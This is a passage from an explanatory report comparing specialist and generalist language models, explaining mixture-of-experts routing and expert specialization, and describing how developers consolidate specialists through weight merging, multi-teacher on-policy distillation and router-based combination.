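The glowing-protein and enzyme tasks account for almost half of the difference in the averages. On the median task the generalist led by about 7 points, and the specialist scored higher on four of the 21 tasks. The specialist's score of 2.57 for glowing proteins suggests that it had barely learned the task, possibly because of how its developers trained it. The laboratory says the generalist did better because its larger size and stronger reasoning let it make better use of the same data. This is plausible, but the rewording may also have helped,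 and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

On the same collection of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 10.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.0. Both are generalists that lacked the specialist's data, and the specialist's average was more than three times as high as either score. The specialist lost only to a generalist trained on the same data, so in this case having the data seems to have mattered much more than leaving other subjects out.

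Baek and colleagues found that a specialist model can also make up for being smaller. They compared their billion-weight model, which had seen specialist data from the start, with a 3-billion-weight model that saw the data only in fine-tuning. The smaller model did better on mathematical proofs. It closed 81% of the gap between the two sizes in music and 23% in chemistry. They suggest that the gain was smaller in chemistry because ordinary web text already contains more material like it.

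The small model's advantage depends on getting the specialist data earlier in training than the large one. When Baek and colleagues added music data to the original training of models of several sizes, the 3-billion-weight model gained the most. A buyer with a specialist dataset might still choose the small model because it is cheaper to run, but the large one would probably perform better if it got the data equally early.

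Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with German medical text in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*. Extra training on this text raised a small model's win rate against a general model with 24 billion weights about 3.5-fold. The researchers say this narrowed the gap but did not close it. A win rate that started at 10%, for example, would rise only to 35%. The specialists also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

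### Generalists before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning doesn't always produce a better specialist. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compares Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned for medicine. UltraMedical did worse on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms. The fine-tuning apparently made the model rely too heavily on a few components that respond to jargon, without reorganizing what it knew. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) also reports that extra training on a subject has sometimes made models worse at predicting text from that subject.

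The most systematic comparison, *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025), tested 18 models on 12 public datasets of medical images, including X-rays, skin photographs and eye scans. It mostly compared general models with medical models of similar size from the same family.

With no further training, the medical models led the generalists by about 7 percentage points in answering questions about images. They also led by about 4 points in diagnosis, but that difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

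Zhong and colleagues then lightly adapted the general models to each dataset. For diagnosis, they kept the models' weights fixed and trained a simple classifier on each model's output. For question answering, they used low-rank adapters and retrained the part that connects images to text. The adapted generalists beat the unadapted specialists by about 18 points in diagnosis and 9 in question answering. On one set of chest X-rays, the average generalist's score rose from 50.4%, no better than chance, to 84.5%, close to the best medical model.

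This comparison favors the generalists because only they had trained on the dataset. A hospital that can adapt a general model could usually adapt a medical one too. Zhong and colleagues adapted both when they tested kinds of images that were rare or missing in the specialists' training. The generalists led by 5 or 6 points on those images, although the result for diagnosis could have been due to chance. The study's main comparisons don't include adapted specialists against adapted generalists on familiar images, where specialists should be most likely to win.

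Even so, adapting a generalist with a few hundred or a few thousand labeled images was often enough to cancel the advantage of expensive medical training. The adapted generalists are also specialists of a sort, but very light ones that can share their main weights.

### How long does a specialist's lead last?

Early history suggests that a specialist model's lead over generalists can be very short. In March 2023, Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights trained on a roughly even mix of financial and general text. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier, and researchers soon found that GPT-4 did better on most of the financial tests they tried. In medicine, Google announced its specialist Med-PaLM 2 that spring. By November, Microsoft researchers had used careful prompting to get higher scores from GPT-4 than Med-PaLM 2 had achieved, with no medical fine-tuning.

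General models have kept overtaking specialists since then. Zhong and colleagues cite a study by Vishwanath and others in which leading general models beat specialized clinical tools on medical knowledge, agreement with clinicians and real clinical questions. Something similar is starting in robotics. AutoLab reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, ranked above all 40 public robot controllers in a comparison covering 42 tasks, with no training specific to those tasks. It still had trouble with precise and fast-changing movements.

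These cases support the claim in *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* that specialists lose their lead within months, at least where the next general model can learn the subject from data its developer already has. The lead should last longer where the data is unusual or private. Biology-Instruction was far ahead of the leading general models on biological sequences, and would presumably have stayed ahead until one of their developers trained on similar data. If a drug company never releases its laboratory results, a model trained on them could keep its lead for years.

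The size of the specialists' lead also depends heavily on what data the generalist was given. Specialists did about 2% better on general questions and 9% better at predicting technical text than a model of the same size with the same data. They scored more than three times as high as a generalist that lacked their data. A much larger generalist that also had the data usually beat them, though not on every task.

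Further progress could make specialists either more or less attractive. Larger models have more room for each subject, and developers have to do more shared training before specialists are worth making. If developers instead keep models small and train them on ever more text, the models run out of room and specialists become more attractive. Seto and colleagues' smallest models, with 125 million weights, did best when they specialized from the beginning. Specialist weights are therefore most likely to keep their advantage in models that must stay small, such as those that run on a phone or handle huge numbers of cheap requests.

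## Does mixture-of-experts routing put the specialists inside one model?

Large models can specialize internally instead of splitting into separate models. A mixture-of-experts model can hold trillions of weights but use only a few percent of them for each token, so its knowledge of code and its knowledge of biology can be stored in partly different weights. Whether this amounts to having separate coding and biology specialists inside one model depends on what the experts do.

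### How routing works

A language model is a stack of layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part processes each token on its own. In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts replace that network, and the router picks a few of them for each token.

Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, describe the usual procedure. The router gives every expert a score for the token, then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The experts with the highest numbers run, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its number:

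y = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the chosen experts

where x is the layer's input for the token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and pᵢ is the router's number for that expert. Many models also have one or two shared experts that run for every token.

Suppose a layer has four experts and uses two for each token. For one token in a biology paper, the router gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, so only experts 1 and 2 run. Real outputs are long lists of numbers, but if each expert produced a single number, 8 for expert 1 and 4 for expert 2, the layer's output would be 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.2. Some models first rescale the two chosen weights to add up to 1, which would make the output 6.5. The next token may go to experts 3 and 4, and each later layer has its own router and experts.

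These models therefore have a total size, which counts every weight, and an active size, which counts only the weights used for one token. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights in total and 104 billion active, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Open Source Models*. The computing needed per token depends mainly on the active size, so Kimi needs roughly as much as a dense model with 104 billion weights, although it stores 27 times as many.

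The extra weights are useful. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained a dense model with a billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion weights, of which it uses a billion for each token. Both trained on 130 billion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, and the dense model scored 33.0%. However, all 14 billion weights have to stay in memory, because the router might send the next token to any expert.

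*Generalist AI doesn't scale* (2024) argues that a group of specialists, with a "dispatcher" to choose between them, takes less compute to train than a generalist because each input updates fewer weights. Mixture-of-experts routing weakens this argument because it provides a similar saving inside a single model, where each token trains only the experts that process it.

### The pressure to use experts evenly

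If nothing prevents it, a router can come to favor a few experts. Those experts then get more training, improve and attract even more tokens, while others sit idle. This wastes memory, and it slows the system down if the busy experts are on a few overloaded chips. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for uneven use:

L = n Σ fᵢPᵢ

where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of the routing that goes to expert i, and Pᵢ is the router's average number for that expert. With four equally used experts, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If the router always sends everything to one expert, the penalty is 4.

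The formula rewards even use of the experts, not specialization by subject, and it can make such specialization less likely. Developers often calculate the penalty over a few documents at a time. If those are all biology papers, the model can reduce the penalty by spreading biology across all its experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min avoided this by calculating the penalty over a much larger and more varied set of documents.

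### What do experts specialize in?

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) describes a disagreement among early studies. Studies of the models Mixtral and OpenMoE in 2024 found that routing depended mostly on the token itself or on grammar. Others, including the developers of OLMoE and DeepSeek's models, reported experts that were chosen more often for particular subjects, such as code.

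The experts differ from one another. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model from Alibaba that uses eight experts at a time. Giving the chosen experts equal weight raised the model's perplexity on general text from 6.64 to 9.95. Picking eight experts at random raised it to 117.39.

Herbst and colleagues used a language model to describe hundreds of experts, based on the passages where each had the most effect. A second language model then used the descriptions to predict which other passages would activate each expert, and it was usually right. Most of the experts had functions much narrower than a subject. In OLMoE, one expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a system for typesetting mathematics, another completes chemical names, and a third processes the rules of role-playing games. A few came closer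 to covering a whole field, such as one that responds to patents and legal documents. But the descriptions are based on the passages where an expert is most active, so they may leave out much of what it does in other passages.

Two other studies measured how much subjects share experts and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, sorted the MMLU questions into nine fields and compared the experts that three models used most in each. For each pair of fields, they divided the number of top experts the two shared by the number of different experts in their combined lists. The average was about 0.87 in all three models. In models that use eight experts at a time, two fields therefore typically shared seven or all eight of their top experts. The researchers call this shared group a "standing committee". It seems to handle grammar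 and the structure of reasoning, while less active experts supply knowledge of particular fields.

*DBES* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for expert specialization, recorded which experts processed each token that five models generated on tasks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine, law and programming. Its isolation score is 0 if a model uses the same experts in the same proportions for every subject, and 1 if the subjects share no experts.

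| Model | Isolation, lowest to highest subject | Preference for particular experts on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Three Qwen3 models | 0.37 to 0.64 | 0.90 to 1.09 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.26 to 0.42 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.22 to 0.40 | 0.31 |

The last column would be zero if a model used all its experts equally. By both measures, the Qwen models specialize by subject much more than the other two. DeepSeek-R1 scored lowest even though it has shared experts, which its developer added so that the other experts could specialize. More specialization went with better performance in code and mathematics, but in some other subjects it was unrelated or negatively related to performance.

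Both studies included Qwen3-30B, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. The way the researchers recorded routing probably matters. Wang, Xu and colleagues generally used only the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions tend to end similarly whatever their subject. This may have exaggerated the overlap between fields.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a more convincing explanation of why earlier researchers disagreed. They ranked neurons, the small units that make up an expert, by how much each contributed to the model's output on a given kind of text, then compared the top 6.25% across texts. Two text samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, depending on the model, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Picking neurons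 at random would give an overlap of about 6%.

Neurons for the same subject are spread unevenly over many experts, and most experts contain neurons for several subjects. On average, 13% to 23% of experts held an unusually large number of the neurons that mattered for only one kind of text, and together they held 66% to 83% of those neurons. The router also used these experts more for their own kind of text. Routing can therefore depend on the subject even if no expert belongs to a single subject.

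The format of the text matters too. Zhou and colleagues found that multiple-choice questions and open-ended tasks in the same subject or language shared only 35% of their top neurons on average.

Experts also divide partly by language. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), about a quarter of the experts in an NVIDIA Nemotron model preferred either Hebrew or English, compared with 56.2% in a Qwen model.

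The software company would therefore find no single expert that does the biologist's job. Biology depends on parts of many experts, and the combination changes constantly. In DBES, on average, fewer than 1% of ten-token stretches had any one expert active throughout.

### Can a developer take the specialists out?

Some experts are essential to everything the model does. Qwen3-30B has 48 layers of 128 experts, or 6,144 in all. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), removing three particular experts raised its perplexity on general text from 8.70 to 59.86, while removing three others raised it only to 8.71. Anyone extracting a biology specialist model therefore has to keep these essential experts as well as the ones that biology uses most.

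*Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* also examined keeping only 128 of the 256 experts in each layer. The 128 that a model used most for code accounted for 81.3% of its routing on code, while the 128 it used most for general text accounted for only 38.0% of that routing. The two sets had 58 experts in common, slightly fewer than the 64 expected if both were chosen at random. A developer could perhaps make a smaller model for code or for general text this way, but a model that kept both sets would need 198 experts per layer and wouldn't be much smaller. These figures measure how often the full model used the experts that were kept, so they don't show how well a smaller model would perform.

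Wang, Bhagia and Min tested ordinary mixture-of-experts models using only the experts most relevant to a subject. Scores on that subject fell by about 10 percentage points with a quarter of the experts and by about 15 with an eighth.

The researchers then trained a model, EMO, so that its experts would work in separable groups. During training, the router averages its scores for each expert over a whole document and selects a pool of experts, for example 32 out of 128. It then selects eight experts from that pool for each token. The size of the pool varies at random, so the model learns to work with groups of different sizes. Documents on similar subjects end up using similar pools, even though nobody labels them by subject.

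EMO lost only about 1 point when run with a quarter of its experts, and about 3 with an eighth. Its experts formed groups for subjects such as health and US politics, whereas those of an ordinary model grouped tokens by features such as prepositions and definite articles. The full EMO model did slightly worse than the ordinary one on four of five sets of general tests, by at most 1.9 points. The loss is small, but both models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones might behave differently.

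A smaller group of experts mainly saves memory. EMO still runs eight experts per token whether it has 32 or 128 to choose from, so the computation per token stays about the same. A small dense specialist can save both memory and computation.

Removing individual neurons works better than removing whole experts when the smaller model has to stay general. When Zhou and colleagues kept the most important 75% of neurons from across all the experts, six models retained 91% to 98% of their original performance on average. This fits their finding that knowledge of a subject is scattered across experts, because cutting out a whole expert also removes neurons that other subjects need.

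Developers can also strengthen a specialty without removing anything. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B further on medical and legal text while steering that text toward experts that already specialized in those fields. Accuracy in those fields rose from 66% to 94.48%, and average performance on general tests rose too. However, the training added about 4.5 billion tokens of new text, which may account for much of the gain.

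### Most leading open models use experts

In November 2026, 11 of the 12 open models that Artificial Analysis lists activated only part of their weights for each token. The *LLM Architecture Gallery* gives details for several of them:

| Model | Total weights | Active weights | Experts used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 16 of 896, plus 2 shared |
| Tencent Hy4 | 770 billion | 49 billion | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared |
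| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 594 billion | 17 billion | 8 of 384 |
| Beam 1.0 (Reflection) | 501 billion | 23 billion | 8 of 256 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (NVIDIA) | 120 billion | 12 billion | 22 of 512, plus 1 shared |
| Qwen3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 27 billion | 27 billion | None (dense) |

More models of this kind are coming. The Allen Institute for AI is preparing the next generation of its open Olmo models with software that can train mixture-of-experts models with trillions of weights (Wiggers, 2026, *Introducing Olmo-core 3*).

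The GenBank objector predicted in 2024 that such designs would beat monolithic models, and that looks correct at the top of the open rankings. Kimi scores 47 on Artificial Analysis' overall index, compared with 20 for the dense Qwen model, but it has about 100 times as many weights. Beam, which has 501 billion weights, scores 18, slightly below the dense model, so the design doesn't guarantee a better result. The rankings leave out closed models, whose developers mostly don't publish their architectures.

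Routing is also becoming more selective. Mixtral used a quarter of its experts for each token, while Kimi uses under 2% of its routed experts. Herbst and colleagues found that individual neurons responded to more specific concepts in models that used a smaller share of their experts. If routing keeps getting more selective, the parts of future models may specialize more finely.

### Why the instances can stay identical

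If the software company ran its coder and biologist as two instances of Kimi, each would contain all of the model's experts, so either could take over the other's job if given the other's context. As specialization inside a network becomes more useful, the company has less reason to keep different networks.

A comment on *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* similarly argues that any worker has to know which job to do, but one machine could hold the experience needed for both job A and job B and switch between them as required. A router makes this kind of switch for every token.

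Internal routing doesn't remove every reason for separate weights, though. Someone who wants to run a model on a laptop can't store 2.8 trillion weights, which would take 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Subjects also share the attention layers and many of the experts, so training on one subject can interfere with what the model learned about another. Continual learning on different jobs would still make two instances' weights diverge.

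Extracting a group of experts doesn't by itself create a new lineage, because the smaller model contains exact copies of weights from the full one. If the company put a code group on one laptop and a biology group on another, it could send both laptops the same update to any expert the groups share. A new lineage begins once a developer trains the extracted group further. *UMoE* (2026) proposes keeping the half of the experts most relevant to a subject and using them to rebuild a full set. A biology model made this way would have as many experts as the original, but its weights would no longer match.

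### When one model starts to look like a federation

Instances of a model are less likely to be identical if different people can train, own or withhold particular experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that an app for children could leave out experts associated with gambling or adult content, and that a developer could restrict access to biomedical experts that might help with misuse. Two customers would then run different sets of weights under the same model name, although both could still receive improvements to any expert they shared.

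The researchers also trained 32 of EMO's experts separately and put them back into the full model. The full model improved, but it didn't do as well as the 32 experts had on their own. Other projects, such as FlexOlmo, train experts separately from the start and then join them into one model.

*Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (2026) predicts a similar pattern on a larger scale, with individual minds becoming more specialized while the systems they belong to become more unified, assuming that no single AI takes over. In a mixture-of-experts model with many contributors, the specialists would be owned and trained separately but would work as one model. How similar its instances were would depend on whether every customer received all the experts and on how well separately trained experts could work together.

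## Can what specialists and copies learn separately be combined again?

Suppose the laboratory-software company makes its coder, reviewer and biologist as three full fine-tunes of one generalist. Their weights start to diverge as soon as training begins. But if the company can cheaply combine them into one model with all their skills, a step called consolidation, they may stay separate only until its next release.

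Developers have three main ways to combine what specialists learn separately. They can merge the specialists' weights, train one model to imitate all of them, or keep the trained parts side by side and use a router to choose between them. They can also synchronize copies while they learn, which leaves less to combine later.

### Averaging the weights

The method that takes the least compute is averaging the specialists' weights, which needs no training. Specialists with a common ancestor have the same arrangement of weights, so a developer can average each weight in one with the matching weight in the other. If a weight is 2.0 in the ancestor, 2.6 in the coder and 1.8 in the biologist, the average of the two specialists is 2.2.

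A variant called task arithmetic adds the specialists' changes to the ancestor:

θ = θ₀ + α Σ(θₖ − θ₀)

where θ₀ stands for the ancestor's weights, θₖ for those of specialist k, and α is a scaling factor that the developer chooses. If α is 1, the weight in the example becomes 2.0 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 2.4. If α is ½, it becomes 2.2, the same as the plain average. A small α dilutes what each specialist learned, while a large one can move the weights somewhere that suits none of them.

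In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. All three had been trained from the same 30-billion-weight model through reinforcement learning. On a scale where the original model scores 0 and the specialists score 1, averaging scored 0.33 and task arithmetic 0.86.

Merging works much less well when the specialists have changed more. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, averaged specialists in mathematics, coding, tool use and safety. The original 7-billion-weight model scored 31.3 overall. The average of the specialists scored 36.9 if they had learned only from worked examples and rewards. If the mathematics and coding specialists had first been trained on a large amount of text about their subjects, the average scored 6.5 and hardly functioned as a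 model.

The weights in a model work together, so the average of two good sets of weights may not be good. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, tested this on six specialists made from one 35-billion-weight model. They moved the original model's weights toward each specialist's in small steps. In business understanding, most of the improvement came early. In general reasoning and in business tasks that require tools, scores barely rose, or fell, until the weights were close to the specialist's. An equal average of the original and all six specialists goes only a seventh of the way toward each. It kept 74% of the gain in business understanding but did worse than the original model at general reasoning and tool use.

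Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, got a better result by merging five specialists that handle both images and text. An equal-weight merge closed 74% of the gap between the base model and a reference score based on the best specialist in each field. However, two of the five had already trained on several fields, and one of those closed about 80% of the gap by itself, so the merged model was slightly worse than the best single specialist. The paper also cites two studies of text specialists with different results: merging recovered most of the specialists' gains in one and closed less than half of the gap in the other.

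### Having specialists correct the student's answers

The method that many developers now use is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which Xiaomi proposed in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). "On-policy" means that the student learns from answers it has written itself. The version that Ma and colleagues describe works like this:

1. The developer gives one model broad training. This model is the common ancestor.
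2. It copies the ancestor and trains each copy in one domain, using whatever tasks and rewards suit that domain. The resulting specialists are the teachers, and their weights no longer change.
3. It starts the student from the common ancestor and gives it tasks from all the domains.
4. The student writes an answer to each task, and the system sends the answer to the teacher for that domain.
5. The teacher reads the answer and calculates, for each token, how likely it would have been to write that token itself.
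6. Training makes the tokens that the teacher favors more likely and the others less likely.

In the simplest version, the correction for each token is

aₜ = log p_teacher(yₜ) − log p_student(yₜ)

where yₜ is the token that the student wrote at position t, and each p is the probability that a model gave it. If the student wrote a word with probability 0.2 and the teacher would have written it with probability 0.4, the correction is log 2, or about 0.69, and the word becomes more likely. If the student's probability was 0.5 and the teacher's was 0.05, the correction is about −2.3.

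An ordinary reward shows only whether the whole answer was right, whereas a teacher gives a correction at every token. The teacher also corrects the student's own answers. If the student trained on answers written by the teacher instead, it would never see how to recover from mistakes that the teacher doesn't make.

Ma and colleagues' student scored 0.94 on the scale from 0 to 1. A model trained on all three domains together scored 0.88, a student trained on answers written by the teachers scored 0.82, and a model trained on the domains one after another scored 0.78. Ma and colleagues then used the method on MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion weights. This student matched or beat the relevant teacher on five of seven tests and trailed by 0.8 and 2.2 points on the other two.

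Developers disagree about how much information the teacher should provide. The simplest version uses only the token the student wrote. *Micius-Flash* (2026), which describes a model made from four specialists, compares the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups the rest together. DeepSeek compares the probabilities of all of the more than 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary. NVIDIA found that richer comparisons did worse on some tasks, while Chang and colleagues and Liang and colleagues found that they helped.

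### Released models made from ten or more specialists

*MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models built with this method. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled more than ten specialists into one student. DeepSeek says this largely avoided the performance losses that often come with merging weights or training on mixed rewards.

In the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), the South Korean company Upstage describes using twelve specialists to make a model with 250 billion weights. Three specialized in reasoning (mathematics, science and code). Five worked as agents, with jobs such as coding, searching and handling office documents. The other four covered instruction following, human preferences, safety and knowing when not to answer. Each training task went to exactly one specialist.

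Upstage considered each specialist too unbalanced to release by itself. It wanted the student only to match its teachers, so it left out the rewards for correct answers that some other developers add, which might have helped the student surpass them. The finished model beats open models of similar size on several tests and is competitive on others. This shows that twelve specialists can be combined into a good model, but it doesn't measure how much of each specialist's skill the model kept.

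NVIDIA did measure this. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it first trained one model on all domains together. As the number of domains grew, each round of training included only a few examples from each, so the model could learn less about any of them. Loussouarn and colleagues found a similar problem in much smaller networks. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialists and distilled them into the shared model, then trained new specialists from the improved model and distilled again.

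| Test | Shared model before | After two rounds | Specialist | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on a computer's command line | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| Fixing software bugs | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| Finding obscure facts online | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

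The shared model beat the specialist on command-line tasks, possibly because it also learned useful skills from the office-work specialist. It gained very little on the hardest academic questions. NVIDIA says this is because the reasoning specialist had trained on a large set of worked solutions, mostly written by a DeepSeek model, that the shared model had never seen. The specialist could only correct what the shared model wrote, and the shared model rarely wrote anything like those solutions.

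If this is right, the method is good at teaching the student to choose better among things it can already do, and much worse at teaching it new knowledge. The software company's biologist might easily teach the shared model when to distrust a measurement, but it would have more trouble passing on the contents of ten thousand papers. The company would probably do better to train the shared model on the papers directly.

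Researchers have also used this approach for image generation. In *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained separate specialists because improving a model at one kind of task often made it worse at another. They then distilled the specialists into a single model.

Repeated branching is close to what Patel imagined, with a central model that creates specialized copies and reabsorbs what they learn. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, a second round with new specialists in mathematics and instruction following raised the student from 0.94 to 0.99. Unlike the copies in Patel's firm, these specialists learn from tasks the developer has prepared rather than from years of doing a job.

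### Six specialists that had drifted apart

Specialists that have only had reinforcement learning tend to stay close to their ancestor, which makes them relatively easy to combine. Liang and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, chose a harder case, in which six specialists had each trained extensively on worked examples before reinforcement learning. The specialists covered instruction following, perception, business tasks with tools, business understanding, general reasoning, and reasoning about the company's own field.

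Liang and colleagues measured how far each specialist had drifted from the original model by comparing the two models' 32 most likely next tokens at each point in a text. The two lists shared 86% of their tokens for the perception specialist but only 69% for the general reasoning specialist. When the overlap is low, the student has more trouble learning from the teacher's corrections.

Their method adds several steps to basic multi-teacher distillation:

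1. Average the weights of the original model and all six specialists, and use the result as the student. This is a poor final model, but it starts 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points closer to each specialist in overlap.
2. Choose questions that a specialist answers correctly and the original model gets wrong.
3. Have the student answer them and the relevant specialist correct it. Questions that the student gets wrong come up again later.
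4. Give every specialist equal influence, however long the answers in its field are.
5. Keep a frozen copy of the student's starting weights as an extra teacher, so that the student doesn't drift away from what it already knows.
6. If one skill still lags, average that specialist into the student again and train briefly, bringing back any other specialist from which the student has moved away.

| Method | Share of the specialists' average gain kept |
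|---|---|
| Averaging weights | 24.1% |
| Basic multi-teacher distillation | 30.0% |
| Best weight-merging method | 42.3% |
| Best earlier distillation method | 79.8% |
| Steps 1 to 5 | 91.3% |
| All six steps | 97.0% |

Removing either the frozen copy or the equal influence lowered performance the most, by about 30 percentage points. Without equal influence, fields with long answers dominate the training, and a typical answer in the tool-using tasks was about five times as long as one in perception. Starting from the original model instead of the average lowered performance by 20 points, and choosing questions at random lowered it by 14.

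These percentages make the differences look larger than they are. The original model averaged 70.1 across the six fields and the specialists averaged 73.7, leaving only about 3.6 points to recover. The full method scored 73.6 and the best earlier one scored 73.0. Many of the tests were also internal to the company. The new method's advantage was much smaller in a second experiment with a public 4-billion-weight model and five specialists, where it kept 97.5% of the gain and the best earlier method kept 94.1%.

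Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a developer can consolidate specialists after they have drifted too far for averaging to work. Consolidating the six also took little compute, about 585 GPU-hours, or around 18 hours on the team's 32 chips, not counting the compute used to train the specialists.

### Joining separately trained parts under a router

The company could instead keep what each specialist learned in its own part of a larger model. *MixtureKit* (Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang, 2025) describes an early method of this kind, Branch-Train-MiX. A developer copies one model several times and trains each copy on different data. The copies' feed-forward networks become the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. The developer averages the remaining parts, such as the attention layers, and adds a router. For the best results, the developer then trains the combined model further,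 normally on data from all the subjects.

That last step is a problem if the data belongs to different organizations. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for owners who can't pool their data, such as hospitals and banks. Everyone starts from the same public model. Each owner builds a small model with two experts, both copied from the public model's feed-forward network. The owner freezes one expert and the attention layers, and trains the other expert on its own data. Because every new expert learns to work alongside the same public one, the new experts should be able to work with each other.

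Each owner also trains a router entry, a list of numbers that represents the kind of text its expert is good at. A developer assembles the final model by collecting the experts and stacking their router entries, without needing to see any of the data. If an owner wants to leave, the developer can remove its expert and router entry.

Shi and colleagues tested the method with a public model and seven datasets that stood in for private ones, including news, code, mathematics and Reddit posts. The public model averaged 42.4 across a wide range of tests. None of the seven specialists scored above 41.8 alone, because each lost general ability as it specialized. The combined model averaged 52.4, compared with 47.6 for the best existing way of combining the specialists.

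A smaller version of FlexOlmo, built with four datasets, scored 47.8. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model that could train on all the data scored 46.3 with the same computing budget and 51.5 with twice the budget. Keeping the data separate therefore did little harm to performance when computing was limited, but a developer who could pool the data and pay for more computing would have done better.

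Morrison and colleagues found that freezing the attention layers works badly in the later stages of training, when a model learns behavior as well as knowledge. A tool-use specialist trained that way scored 20.3 on tool use, compared with 46.4 when it could also adjust the layers that handle new kinds of token. In their method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), they unfreeze more of the shared layers as training goes on, average those layers when they join the experts, and then train only the router.

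| Method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 |
| Further training on all the new subjects | 45.3 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 |
| BAR | 49.1 |
| Retraining on all subjects, including the large subject texts | 50.5 |

BAR makes it much easier to improve one skill. When Morrison and colleagues replaced the coding expert with a better one, the combined model's coding score rose by 16.5 points and its scores in other areas changed by less than 2. They had to train only the new expert and the router. Full retraining covers every subject again at each update, so the total amount of training needed to add subjects one by one grows with the square of their number.

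The disadvantage is that the combined models are large. FlexOlmo grew from 7 billion weights to 37 billion with seven added experts, or about 4.3 billion for each. BAR has the same basic design and four added experts, so it probably has around 24 billion weights. The retrained model that slightly outperformed it has only 7 billion. BAR also needs most of its experts active at once, scoring 48.2 with four of the five but only 38.8 with two. It therefore gets little of the saving in computation that mixture-of-experts models usually provide.

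### Keeping copies in step while they learn

A developer can avoid much of this work if its copies never drift far apart. Large training runs already keep copies close together on a small scale. In Upstage's system, one group of chips updates the weights while another runs many instances that attempt tasks. Some tasks take far longer than others, so the system doesn't wait for them all to finish. When new weights are ready, every instance pauses, loads them and continues its answer from where it stopped. Several successive versions of the model may therefore write different parts of one answer.

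The system labels each token with the model version that wrote it, and the trainer ignores tokens that are too old. Suppose the limit is three updates and the trainer has reached version 20. If version 15 wrote the first 2,000 tokens of a 10,000-token answer and versions 17 to 20 wrote the rest, the trainer learns only from the last 8,000 tokens, or 80% of the answer. If too little of an answer is recent, the system discards all of it.

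This is a working version of the fleet that a defender of pooling described in the 2024 dispute over whether fine-tunes can be combined. But unlike a million workers in a million different jobs, Upstage's instances work for a limited period on tasks the developer chose, using chips with fast connections.

In DiLoCo, a low-communication training method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, groups of chips in different places each train their own copy of a model for hundreds of steps, then average their changes and continue from the result. DiLoCo also relies on weight averaging, but does it before the copies drift too far apart for it to work. Federated learning uses a similar approach to train on data that its owners don't share. Shi and colleagues say that developers rarely use it for language models because keeping the participants synchronized is expensive and the results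 are worse.

Synchronization also doesn't solve forgetting. When Ma and colleagues trained one model on three domains in turn, it got worse at mathematics while learning software engineering. Morrison and colleagues fine-tuned a specialist on mathematics alone, and its score for general conversation fell from 48.9 to 15.7. Mixing general examples into the training kept that score at 40.9, and the specialist also became better at mathematics.

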